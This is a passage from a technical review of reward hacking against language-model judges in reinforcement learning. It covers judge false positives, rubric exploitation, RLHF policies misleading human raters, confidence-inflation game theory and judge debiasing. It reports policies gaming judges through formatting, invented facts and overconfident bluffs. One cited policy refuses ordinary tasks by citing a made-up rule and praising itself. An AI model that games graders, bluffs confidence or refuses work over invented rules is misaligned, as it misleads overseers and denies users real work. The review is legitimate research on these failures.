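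Newer judges also have fewer of these crude flaws. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' patterns on at most 1.5% of problems, far too rarely for a policy to exploit them. The slightly older Qwen3.6-35B accepted one pattern on 85% of problems and almost never accepted the others.

### Why hard questions make it worse

Every exploited run in Lyu and colleagues' main experiment used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with planted patterns ended in exploitation. None of the 12 runs on easy problems ended in exploitation, even though some patterns in those runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

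Part of the explanation is how GRPO scales rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer has the advantage

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

When the judge accepts only one of eight answers (q = 1/8), that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. When it accepts six, each gets only 0.54. (Both values are about 6% lower than the formula in the first section gives, because the software divides by a slightly larger estimate of the standard deviation.) On a hard problem, a false claim of correctness is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training strongly reinforces it. On an easy problem, the judge also accepts several honest answers, so the false claim gets a smaller advantage. In the actual runs, the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

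A pattern must also do better than the policy's other answers. Its average advantage is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the average answer. Take pattern A, with its false-positive rate of 61%. On hard problems the judge accepted about 22% of all answers, so A has an average advantage of about 0.94. On easy problems vulnerable judges accepted around 64%, which would put it at −0.06, and training would slowly discourage the pattern. The flaw in the judge is the same in both cases, but on easy problems the policy does slightly better by solving the problem.

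Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, would not remove the difference, because an accepted exploit would still be worth about twice as much on hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain all of it. Still, the pattern is consistent with other evidence. Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to tamper with their own checker do so most readily when honest rewards are scarce. They also describe results from Egashira and colleagues, in which the damage depended on how often the policy initially produced a trigger, multiplied by the extra reward the trigger brought. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it brought too little extra reward.

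### From a flaw to a gap

Once a policy has found a flaw, the judge's scores and the truth move apart. The first section gave the judge's acceptance rate as TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ), where θ is the policy's accuracy. Subtracting θ, and writing FNR for the share of right answers that the judge rejects (1 − TPR), gives the judge-truth gap:

gap = (1 − θ) × FPR − θ × FNR

For the judge in the first section, the gap is 0.15 − 0.05, or 10 points. Training then widened it by raising FPR while accuracy stayed the same. The gap can never exceed 1 − θ, the policy's error rate, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. This limit holds for any judge, so experiments can't falsify it, although *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) presents it as a falsifiable bound. Experiments can show how close training gets to the limit.

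Random errors do much less harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, chosen at random. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

### A model that judges its own answers

Zhou measured the gap in self-play, where one model writes answers, judges them without a reference and then trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems. Each training pair matched an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected, and direct preference optimization made answers like the accepted one more likely. After two rounds of this, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems, comparing each final answer with an answer key that was not used in training.

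The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The final gap between acceptance and accuracy was 0.74, out of a possible 0.79 or so. Training produced only about a third of that gap. The judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers at the start, which with an accuracy of 0.21 gives a gap of about 0.51. In the run with the smallest effect, training raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 65% to 91%.

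Accuracy was so low because Zhou deliberately handicapped the policy by making it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off. The same model solves most of these problems when it can reason first. The table shows how the result depends on this handicap. The middle columns are in percentage points.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
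|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 | 74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 | 62 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 84% | 16 | 9 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 | −4 | not reported |

With reasoning, the gap is small mainly because few answers are wrong. The judge still accepts more than half of the wrong answers, so the gap would probably grow if a developer gave the same policy harder problems.

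To check that the judge's verdicts were responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and data but used exact match to the answer key as the reward. The gap then moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three. In the matching runs with the judge as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. So whether training on preference pairs makes wrong answers more acceptable depends on the reward.

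Judges that had taken no part in training also accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers after it. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B, so the policy had evidently learned more than a quirk of its own judge. Padding can't explain the effect, because the accepted errors were shorter on average than before training. They were tidy in structure but wrong in their arithmetic. Requiring all three model families to agree did not solve the problem, but making the judge work out its own answer first largely did.

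The result is less certain for other policies. Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A Llama policy showed a weaker effect, probably because its judge accepted only 13% of wrong answers at the start.

Picking answers by the judge's verdict can widen the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate, even without training. Zhou had a small Qwen model, this time with its reasoning turned on, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them. The acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points with a single program per problem, and by 59 points with the program the judge rated highest out of 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A developer who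 generates many answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest is selecting for the judge's errors, as a training run does.

### A judge that had the reference answer

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case in which the judge, unlike Zhou's, had an answer key. Su was training each of four models with each of four reward mixtures, 16 runs in all. One reward came from GPT-4o, which followed long, detailed grading instructions to compare the policy's answers to factual questions with reference answers.

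In one run, Qwen3-4B trained on this reward alone. Its scores barely changed for about 400 steps, then rose sharply within the next few hundred, including on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that was not in the training data. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers to 150 of these questions as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. For the untrained model, these figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. The judge was fairly consistent, marking between 32% and 34% of the trained model's answers as correct when Su repeated the grading five times. The training curve peaks much higher, at about 95% judged correct, and Su does not explain the difference.

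The policy had mostly learned to use headings, bullet points and bold text, and to write longer answers. To test whether layout alone could sway the judge, Su had GPT-4o reformat each model's answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The exploiting policy's score fell by 4 points on the training task but rose by 10 points on SimpleQA, almost as much as the others. Su argues that this policy gained little because its layout was already close to what the judge rewarded, but that fits only the training-task result. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the exploiting policy's scores fell slightly on both. Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference, so some of the gains may have come from GPT-4o adding correct information.

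The new layout also included sections of invented background facts. These appeared in more than half of the policy's answers to one set of questions, compared with at most 13% in any other run. A reader or a judge could take such a section as a sign that the answer is based on facts.

The other 15 runs showed nothing unusual, but this is only partly reassuring because four of them trained only on mathematics with a rule-based checker and never used this judge. The exploit appeared in one of the four runs that trained on GPT-4o's verdicts alone. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem again in many further runs. Since the exploit had appeared only once before, this does not establish that the new prompt is safer.

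### Judges that reason before they score

Letting the judge reason before it scores should help, and Liu and colleagues tested this with the training loop described in the first section. They used one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They had it score about 164,000 answers, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold standard's reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained policies against the small judges and had the gold standard score the policies' answers to new prompts.

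Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually hacked it. Most received the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge first rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model and a rubric written by the gold-standard judge also failed to prevent it.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges received high scores from both the training judge and the gold standard. A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers did little to predict this result. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but only policies trained against the second received high scores from the gold standard.

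But when Liu and colleagues read the best-scoring policy's outputs, they found that it wasn't doing the tasks. Asked for a short essay about good habits, it refused, cited a made-up rule against writing essays, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The gold-standard judge accepted the invented rule and the self-praise, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against exactly this.

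The same trick also worked on a different judge and test. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model. The policy scored only 39.1% on the harder general prompts, but a version trained against a judge that compares answers in pairs reached 86.2% on them, level with o3. Policies that started from two other models scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

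Reasoning judges trained without the gold standard's reasoning behaved like the judges that did not reason, and the policies trained with them scored poorly with the gold standard. One plausible explanation is that the judges that did learn to imitate this reasoning also picked up the gold standard's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold standard. If so, a stronger model from the same line of training is a poor choice for checking whether a policy has hacked its judge.

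### Rubrics, and credit for what an answer mentions

Another way to make a judge harder to fool is to break its task into small parts. With a rubric reward, the judge decides whether an answer meets each item on a list, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

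Instead of measuring the false-positive rate over all items, they looked at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 steps, they took the items that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the panel rejects / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medical: start | Medical: end | Science: start | Science: end |
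|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 65% | 63% | 75% |

By the end of training, most of the reward the policy got from the weak judge was undeserved. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical items, which few people would have found alarming. These rates are probably underestimates, because they count an item as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, but medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise.

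The two judges' wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave full credit for an item when the answer met only part of it, assumed something the answer did not state, or accepted the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other, but in similar proportions.

The training reward kept rising to the end, even though the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure, using the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As training makes the policy better at meeting the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities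 move closer together. With the weak judge, they stopped converging at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving.

Using a strong judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were also biased. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and only 9% to being correct or leaving things out. After medical training with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. A rubric that rewards an answer for mentioning a fact does so whether or not the rest of the answer is true, and a judge cannot correct that by applying the rubric more carefully.

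### The earlier experiment with human raters

Research on this kind of training began with people as the judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. The reward came from a model of human preferences. Paid raters then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with the story in front of them. The model's accuracy barely changed, but the share of wrong answers raters accepted rose by 24.1 points in one version of the experiment, from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a similar experiment with computer programs, it rose by 18.3 points.

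A later re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on how far this result applies to normal training. It found that the code cut the stories from around 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before passing them to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, some 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could rarely find the right answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not have recognised a right answer and could reward only how persuasive the argument was.

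Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments, but gave both models the full stories, used a newer Llama model and allowed some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the clear pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but it may not explain all of the original hacking.

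They did not repeat the part of Wen and colleagues' study with human raters. Those raters did become worse at spotting wrong answers, even if the training that produced the answers was odd. The study therefore still shows that a policy trained to score well on a model of human preferences can mislead real people. It is weak evidence about how often this happens when the policy has a fair chance of being right, because honest answers were rarely rewarded in its training, as with Zhou's suppressed reasoning and Lyu's hard problems.

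### Errors that stay put and errors that spread

The largest set of training runs suggests that many of a judge's errors do limited damage. Yue and Vance trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge that had trained a policy accepted its wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

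They also built an artificial judge that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with its verdict on each question-answer pair fixed in advance. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had found and memorised the ones the judge accepted. On new questions, it accepted 35–36%, about the rate expected by chance.

This seems to contradict Zhou, whose policy fooled its judge on new problems. The difference is probably because Yue and Vance's policies had to reply in a few words with no explanation, so they could change only which name or date they gave. Zhou's policy also wrote out some working, so it could learn a way of presenting answers that suits any problem. Yue and Vance's result on length supports this explanation, since the effect of rewarding long answers did carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance's training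 also kept the policies close to the starting model. When they removed this restriction, accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge.

A judge's errors about a whole kind of question also spread, and the policy can take them further than the judge did. Yue and Vance made a judge stricter to teach the policy to admit ignorance, but it rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, a Llama policy trained with this judge said "I don't know" for 98% of such capitals that it had known before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it had not forgotten most of them.

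To confirm the cause, they took a judge that accepted the same number of answers as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The policy refused 5% of questions about former capitals it knew when the judge accepted all 12, and 90% when the judge rejected them all. Another judge rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones, so the judge's 38-point gap had become an 84-point gap. The policy's overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" did not reveal this, because it refused less often on other kinds of question.

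## Discounting confident claims

If training rewards a confident tone, a developer could tell the judge to give that tone less weight. The right discount depends on how often the policy sounds confident when it is wrong, and training changes that rate.

### What a confident tone is worth

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, and it states all of these confidently. It also states 10% of its wrong answers confidently and hedges the rest. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right and confident, 4 are wrong and confident, and 36 are wrong and hedged. A confident answer is therefore right 60 times out of 64, or 94% of the time. This is Bayes' rule:

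P(right | confident) = P(right) × P(confident | right) / P(confident)

If the policy learns to state half of its wrong answers confidently, only 75% of its confident answers are correct. If it states all of them confidently, this falls to 60%, the policy's overall accuracy. A judge that still assumes 94% then overestimates the accuracy of confident answers by 34 points. The judge can avoid this error by assuming that confidence is inflated.

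The discount doesn't restore the information that tone used to carry. At first, a judge that accepts confident answers and rejects hedged ones gives the correct verdict on 96 answers out of 100. Once every answer sounds the same, a judge with no other evidence is correct on 60 if it accepts them all and on 40 if it rejects them all.

Lee and colleagues' correction for judge errors has a similar limit. If a judge approves everything, its approval rate is 100% whatever the true accuracy. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are then equal, so the formula divides by zero.

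### Inflated language that listeners can decode

Economists have studied when a listener can undo a speaker's exaggeration. In the standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a speaker knows a number x and sends a message about it, and a listener then chooses an action y. The listener wants y to equal x, while the speaker wants it to equal x + b, where b is the speaker's bias, which both of them know. The model is called cheap talk because the message affects their payoffs only through the listener's action.

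In this model, the speaker can't credibly report x exactly. If the listener believed exact reports, the speaker would add b. The listener would learn to subtract b, and the speaker would then add more. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the speaker can send only vague messages, so the listener's estimates are right on average but less precise. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and b is 10. The most informative equilibrium has just two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", and the listener responds with 15 and 65. When x is exactly 30, the speaker wants 40, which is equally far from both responses, so the speaker has no reason to misreport. With a bias of 25 or more, messages carry no information at all.

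Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add listeners who believe whatever they hear. One of their examples is a stock analyst who addresses a whole market, in which some investors take the recommendation literally and others allow for the analyst's interests. Let a be the share of naive listeners. They act on the message m itself, while sophisticated listeners work out x from it. The speaker cares about the average response:

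average response = (1 − a)x + a·m

Setting this equal to the speaker's ideal, x + b, gives

m = x + b/a

The table shows the result when the truth is 50 and the bias is 10.

| Share of naive listeners | Message | Naive listeners act on | Sophisticated listeners act on | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| Half | 70 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| A quarter | 90 | 90 | 50 | 60 |

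The speaker gets the ideal average each time. As naive listeners become rarer, the speaker exaggerates more and so deceives each one more badly.

This matches the paper's first theorem, which is that if the scale has no upper end, there is exactly one equilibrium in which the message rises smoothly with the truth. In that equilibrium, the speaker sends the message that would be best if sophisticated listeners already knew x. The speaker can't gain by sending something else. Sophisticated listeners subtract b/a from any message, so the average response to m is m − b/a + b, which equals the ideal x + b only when m = x + b/a.

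Kartik and colleagues get the same formula for a single listener who is naive with probability a, which is closer to the case of a policy and one judge. Suppose a is one half, the truth is 50, and the speaker wants a response of 60. The speaker sends 70. A sophisticated listener responds with 50, which is 10 lower than the speaker wants, and a naive listener responds with 70, which is 10 higher. A slightly higher message would move the sophisticated listener's response closer to 60 and the naive listener's further from it by the same amount, so the speaker stops at 70.

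The speaker stops exaggerating there only because a naive listener can overreact. A policy in training usually has no such limit, because its reward keeps rising with the judge's score or depends only on acceptance. A judge that believes too much doesn't lower that reward, so the policy has no incentive to stop exaggerating before the top of the scale.

### Why decoding fails at 100%

Confidence can't go above 100%. In the example with a bias of 10 and half of listeners naive, the speaker adds 20 to the truth, which is impossible when the truth is above 80. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) shows that on a scale with a maximum, low values remain decodable, but high ones bunch together near the top.

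On a scale from 0 to 100, their formula puts the cutoff at 76. When the truth is below the cutoff, the speaker adds 20 as before, so a sophisticated listener who hears 90 knows the truth is 70. When the truth is above it, the speaker always says 100, and the listener can infer only that the truth is between 76 and 100. The listener's best guess is the midpoint, 88, which is too high for some speakers and too low for others. If the naive share falls to a quarter, the cutoff falls to 60, so more sophisticated audiences receive less information.

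Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching naive listeners to be sceptical can backfire. If every listener in the example is naive, the speaker overstates by 10 almost everywhere, and the average squared error of the listeners' actions is about 93. If every listener is sophisticated, the speaker can send only the two vague messages, and the error rises to about 308.

This result depends on the speaker's bias being small. If the speaker always wants the highest possible response, every message is 100. Naive listeners then have an average squared error of about 3,333, while sophisticated ones ignore the message and choose 50, which reduces the error to about 833. A policy rewarded for acceptance is closer to this speaker than to one with a small bias, so scepticism protects its judge from some errors, even though it recovers no information.

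People in laboratory versions of these games also exaggerate. Ottaviani and Squintani cite an experiment by Cai and Wang in which speakers with a large bias sent the highest available message 57% of the time. The highest messages were less informative than the low ones, as the model predicts.

### An agent with a reputation to protect

In these models the speaker and listener meet only once. Repeated meetings might make the speaker more honest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a two-round game. In each round an AI agent privately learns whether a task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and reports high or low confidence. The user can do the task personally at a cost of 0.50 or pay the agent 0.10 to try it. A finished task is worth 1, so delegating makes sense if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent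 keeps the fee even if it fails, and the user sees whether it succeeded only after delegating.

Some agents always report honestly. The others, which Arghal and colleagues call strategic, maximise their fees. The user doesn't know which kind an agent is or how often it gets easy tasks.

Strategic agents can't all report honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected them to, the user would take every report of high confidence to mean the task was easy, and blame any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. In the last round, strategic agents have no reputation left to protect, so they always report high confidence if that gets them the task.

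A user who expects this can apply Bayes' rule. Suppose half of agents are honest and half of tasks are easy. Out of 100 tasks, 50 produce honest high reports and 25 produce bluffs, so tasks with high reports succeed about 62% of the time and the user still delegates. If only 40% of agents are honest, bluffs rise to 30 and the success rate falls to just under 59%. The user then stops delegating altogether, even on easy tasks, where high reports are accurate.

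A bluff in the first round earns a fee now but may cost the agent the next one. Arghal and colleagues work out what happens when the user delegates only after high reports:

- If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task.
- If a failure would end that trust but a success would not, the agent risks an 85% chance of losing the next fee. It bluffs on every hard task if the first round has more than about 46% of the weight in its total payoff, and on some of them otherwise.
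- If even a success would not preserve trust, it bluffs on every hard task when the first round counts for more than the second, and on some of them otherwise.

Reputation therefore reduces bluffing but never ends it. If agents stopped bluffing completely, the user would again excuse every failure, and bluffing would carry no penalty. In the second case, making the agent more patient doesn't reduce the bluffing rate further once the weight is below 46%.

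### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's place. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. Across about 4,000 reports and 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. In the cases where theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on only 72%, partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate.

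The prompt described the model as a strategic agent whose signal need not match the truth, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that the model finds profitable false reports when told to seek profit, but not how often it would make them without that instruction. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording, from 62% to 86% across four other versions.

In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its own chance of being right. It answered each question once normally and once inside the game.

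| | Asked normally | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, mostly because accuracy fell, a drop that Arghal and colleagues can't fully explain. The third row matters more to a judge because it shows that stated confidence became a weaker guide to which answers were right. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%, and this kind of bunching makes decoding impossible.

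Using the bluffing rates from the first test, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believes the false reports loses 68% of what honest delegation would have gained. Scepticism can recover only 29% of this loss, even if the user knows exactly how often agents bluff and how many are honest and able. These figures partly depend on an assumption, since about two-thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the researchers assume that strategic agents always bluff.

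Users can also be too sceptical. If every agent is strategic but more than 73% of them are highly able, a user who takes reports at face value does better than one who knows the bluffing rate but underestimates the agents' ability.

### Judges that question their own verdicts

Prompting can make language-model judges more sceptical without retraining. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* compares two methods. The first adds a warning to the prompt that describes a bias and tells the judge to ignore the feature that causes it. In the second, self-debiasing, the judge first gives an ordinary verdict. It then receives that verdict with a description of the bias, reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict, and decides again.

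The tests for confidence and authority each have 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. In the confidence test, a rewriting model made the wrong answer assertive and the right one tentative. In the authority test, it added invented citations or institutions to the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Confidence: ordinary prompt | warning | self-debiasing | Authority: ordinary prompt | warning | self-debiasing |
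|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

On confidence the judges were already good, and both methods helped a little. On authority, the warning helped all three judges more than self-debiasing did. It is also much cheaper, since it only lengthens the prompt, while self-debiasing adds two more steps to each verdict. (A developer can reduce this cost by reusing the stored computation for the text the judge has already read.)

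Self-debiasing corrected only 28 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 mistakes on authority, while the warning corrected 62. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed, and the wrong answer cited the paper as having documented a link with vaccination. When the judge reviewed its verdict, it recognised that the research was fraudulent. But it found no bias, because the answer seemed more relevant to the question, so it kept the verdict. Self-debiasing can miss such mistakes because the judge reviews its reasons for choosing an answer, and it can give a reason that seems unbiased for a wrong choice.

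These tests, like the phone-charging example from the same paper, can't detect excessive scepticism. A judge that always chose the tentative answer would score 100% on the confidence test. The authority test also mixes two cues, because the rewriting model made the right answers sound casual or unsure. In the Wakefield example, the right answer ends with "not totally sure though".

The warning against confidence bias also instructs the judge to ignore how certain the author sounds. This discards useful evidence if the judge doesn't know the facts and the policy's hedges are informative.

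### When scepticism hides real differences

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured what judges lose when they are told to ignore citations. They first had judges compare pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels and similar markers. The correct verdict was a tie, but with an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time on one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. In contrast, the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study avoided citations, perhaps because the citations in that study were invented academic references.

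Stricter prompts removed this preference. Zhao and colleagues then tried the prompts on 100 pairs of correct answers. In each pair, only one answer had citations, and that answer omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the plain, complete answer in 91 pairs. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer every time. With a prompt that put correctness first, it did so in 71.5% of comparisons and called the rest ties. The rate at which GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer fell to 2% under the strictest prompt, which is unsurprising because that prompt was designed to require ties.

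A developer could easily miss this loss, because the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was right and the other wrong. Their scepticism left them unable to detect smaller differences in quality.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of this ability by splitting the task into two model calls. The first rewrites the answers as standard records, which leave out the source labels but keep the reasoning and note any missing support. The second compares the records. The three judges then chose the better answer 97–100% of the time, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the cost of a single call. The first call may already do part of the judging, since it looks for missing support.

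A statistical correction faces the same problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for presentation. Leaving out the effect of answer order, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* are

(θₐ − θ_b) + c(xₐ − x_b)

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as elaborate wording, and c is how strongly the judge favors that feature. For any δ, adding δ·x to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged. So if elaborate answers win more often, we can't tell from the verdicts whether the judge favors elaboration or the elaborate answers are better. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate the two explanations. Xu and colleagues tested elaboration, but the same algebra applies to a confident tone.

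The usual correction assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature being corrected for. This assumption worked on test pairs designed so that the worse answer looked more attractive. On those pairs, a correction for length and formatting, fitted to human labels, raised one judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. But on a set of summaries where people rated longer ones higher, the share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43% after correcting for length. Confidence from a well-calibrated policy is like length in those summaries, because it is correlated with quality.

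Xu and colleagues suggest using a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. With 10 or more labels, their rule never applied the correction in 6,000 trials where it would have been harmful. But when the feature was misleading, the rule applied the correction in only 34% of cases with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

Showing the judge the same answer in two tones reveals how strongly it responds to tone, but how strongly it should respond depends on how often the policy is right when it uses each tone.

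### Why a discount doesn't make the honest report pay

Even a judge with perfectly accurate beliefs can give a policy the wrong incentive. Suppose the judge in the first example rewards each answer with its probability of being right, given its tone. A confident answer gets 0.94 and a hedged one gets 0, since every hedged answer is wrong, so the policy learns to stop hedging. The judge responds by lowering the reward for confidence to 0.60, but that is still more than a hedged answer got, so the policy doesn't go back to hedging.

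A fixed discount can make things worse. Suppose the developer uses the judge from the first section, whose acceptance rates are in the top row of the table, and subtracts an amount d from the reward for every flat answer.

| Discount d | Right and flat | Right and hedged | Wrong and flat | Wrong and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
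| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

With a discount of 0.2, the policy gets the most reward by hedging its right answers and stating its wrong ones flatly, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. With a discount of 0.6, it gets the most reward by hedging every answer, so its wording again doesn't show which answers are right.

In general, let G_right be the increase in acceptance that flat wording brings to a right answer, and G_wrong the increase it brings to a wrong one. If the policy's answer is right with probability q, the expected gain from stating it flatly is

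q × G_right + (1 − q) × G_wrong − d

The policy should state an answer flatly when q is high and hedge when q is low. Doing so maximizes its reward only if G_wrong < d < G_right. Here G_right is 0 and G_wrong is 0.5, so no value of d works. The discount can set how sure a policy should be before it states an answer flatly, but only if the judge already gives confidence more credit on right answers than on wrong ones.

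Under GRPO, a uniform discount can also have no effect. If all eight answers to a question are unhedged, subtracting the same amount from each leaves every advantage unchanged, so adding the discount after the policy has stopped hedging does nothing. To favor accurate confidence, the reward has to depend on something that differs between right and wrong answers, such as a later outcome or a solution the judge works out itself.

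## Rewards tied to outcomes, audits and stated probabilities

The simplest reward that depends on outcomes gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability q earns q on average and abstaining earns nothing, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. A policy trained this way learns to guess even if the answer key is perfect.

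A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use a scheme that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025. The developer chooses a confidence t below which the policy should abstain. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). On average, answering then earns

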